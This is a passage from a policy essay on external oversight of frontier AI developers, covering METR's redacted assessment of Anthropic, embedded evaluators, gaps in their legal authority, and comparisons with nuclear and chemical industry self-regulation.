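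METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that the redactions were important, and it listed what it could not discuss. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

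The reason for the redactions is plausible, since rivals could use a description of what speeds up research at Anthropic, but it is also convenient for the company. INPO also kept its plant reports from the public, but it still had leverage because other chief executives and the insurer learned the results and INPO could go to a regulator. METR can see the evidence but cannot punish anyone. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would give the evidence to people who can impose penalties.

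The assessment may nevertheless have affected what Anthropic admitted. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors the same week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10. It was already moving toward that declaration and had its own legal reasons to warn investors, so METR probably did no more than hasten it.

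### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in September for every leading AI company to permanently host outside evaluators with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately. He conceded that although Anthropic's published reports ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

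Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody had settled how to pay for them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six had company equipment and desks. Anthropic can still require some redactions, but the terms are better than those for some earlier reviews because it can no longer veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

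Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it checks. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. METR also helped design the first version of the policy whose thresholds it now assesses.

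METR's conduct so far counts against the worry about closeness, though the worry is reasonable. METR publicly rejected the reasoning in one risk report and questioned a central claim in the next. The objection about authority is much harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisors home, and they represent a government that can order it to change. Accenture raises a further problem because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a commercial interest in businesses' confidence in AI. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate.

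Legislation could supply some of the missing authority. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the law require companies to publish risk reports and engage independent evaluators regularly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then included embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law, along with limits on how fast AI could be used to build its successors. Other companies have so far committed to less. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made another voluntary promise, to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

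A legal requirement can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed CAISI could not delay a release past that date. INPO also had no power to close plants, but it could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did.

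### Comparison between companies

INPO grades every operator on the same scale. Anthropic's public record of its safety roadmap lets readers compare the company only with its own earlier goals. It shows, for example, that Anthropic reported meeting one goal early and replaced another. This is better than Responsible Care's private self-assessments because outsiders can see when a goal changes. But Anthropic judges its own progress and can change the goals, and no rival is working towards the same ones. The proposed duty to list every change to a framework would make revisions easier to spot, but it would not make companies easier to compare.

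Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This roughly resembles the informal pressure that Responsible Care relied on, except that a rival that ignores it loses a researcher.

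Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but argues that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much researchers care. That error might be good for safety. The larger limitation is that candidates mostly judge the practices they can see, which are the kind a company can adopt for appearance.

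### Where the comparison with other industries fails

King and Lenox could compare about 1,500 companies, while the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier AI developers. With only five companies, no statistical test can separate the effect of a framework from the other differences between them. However, economists expect small groups to cooperate more easily, because one or two members may gain enough from a good collective reputation to contribute more than their share. The institute also thinks a government could assess five companies itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private evaluators.

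The older examples are less encouraging because AI develops so quickly. The pressure on the Equator banks built up over years, and the chemical industry took more than a decade to add outside verification. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later. If the pace of progress really had doubled, Anthropic would have made about eight months of progress at the old pace by then. An inspection of a power plant stays useful for much longer because the plant changes little between inspections.

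AI also has nothing like the toxic release data. To measure safety, King and Lenox could count pounds of arsenic instead of accidents, which are rare and give little information about any one company. METR's scores measure how capable Anthropic's models are, but a more capable model may be more or less dangerous, depending on its safeguards. Without such data, an insurer in INPO's position would struggle to set a premium.

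Incidents can also go unrecorded. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, that OpenAI did not report. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report. Even with a fuller record, it would take years to learn whether companies that keep their promises have fewer accidents, but evaluators would have something to check other than what the companies had written themselves.
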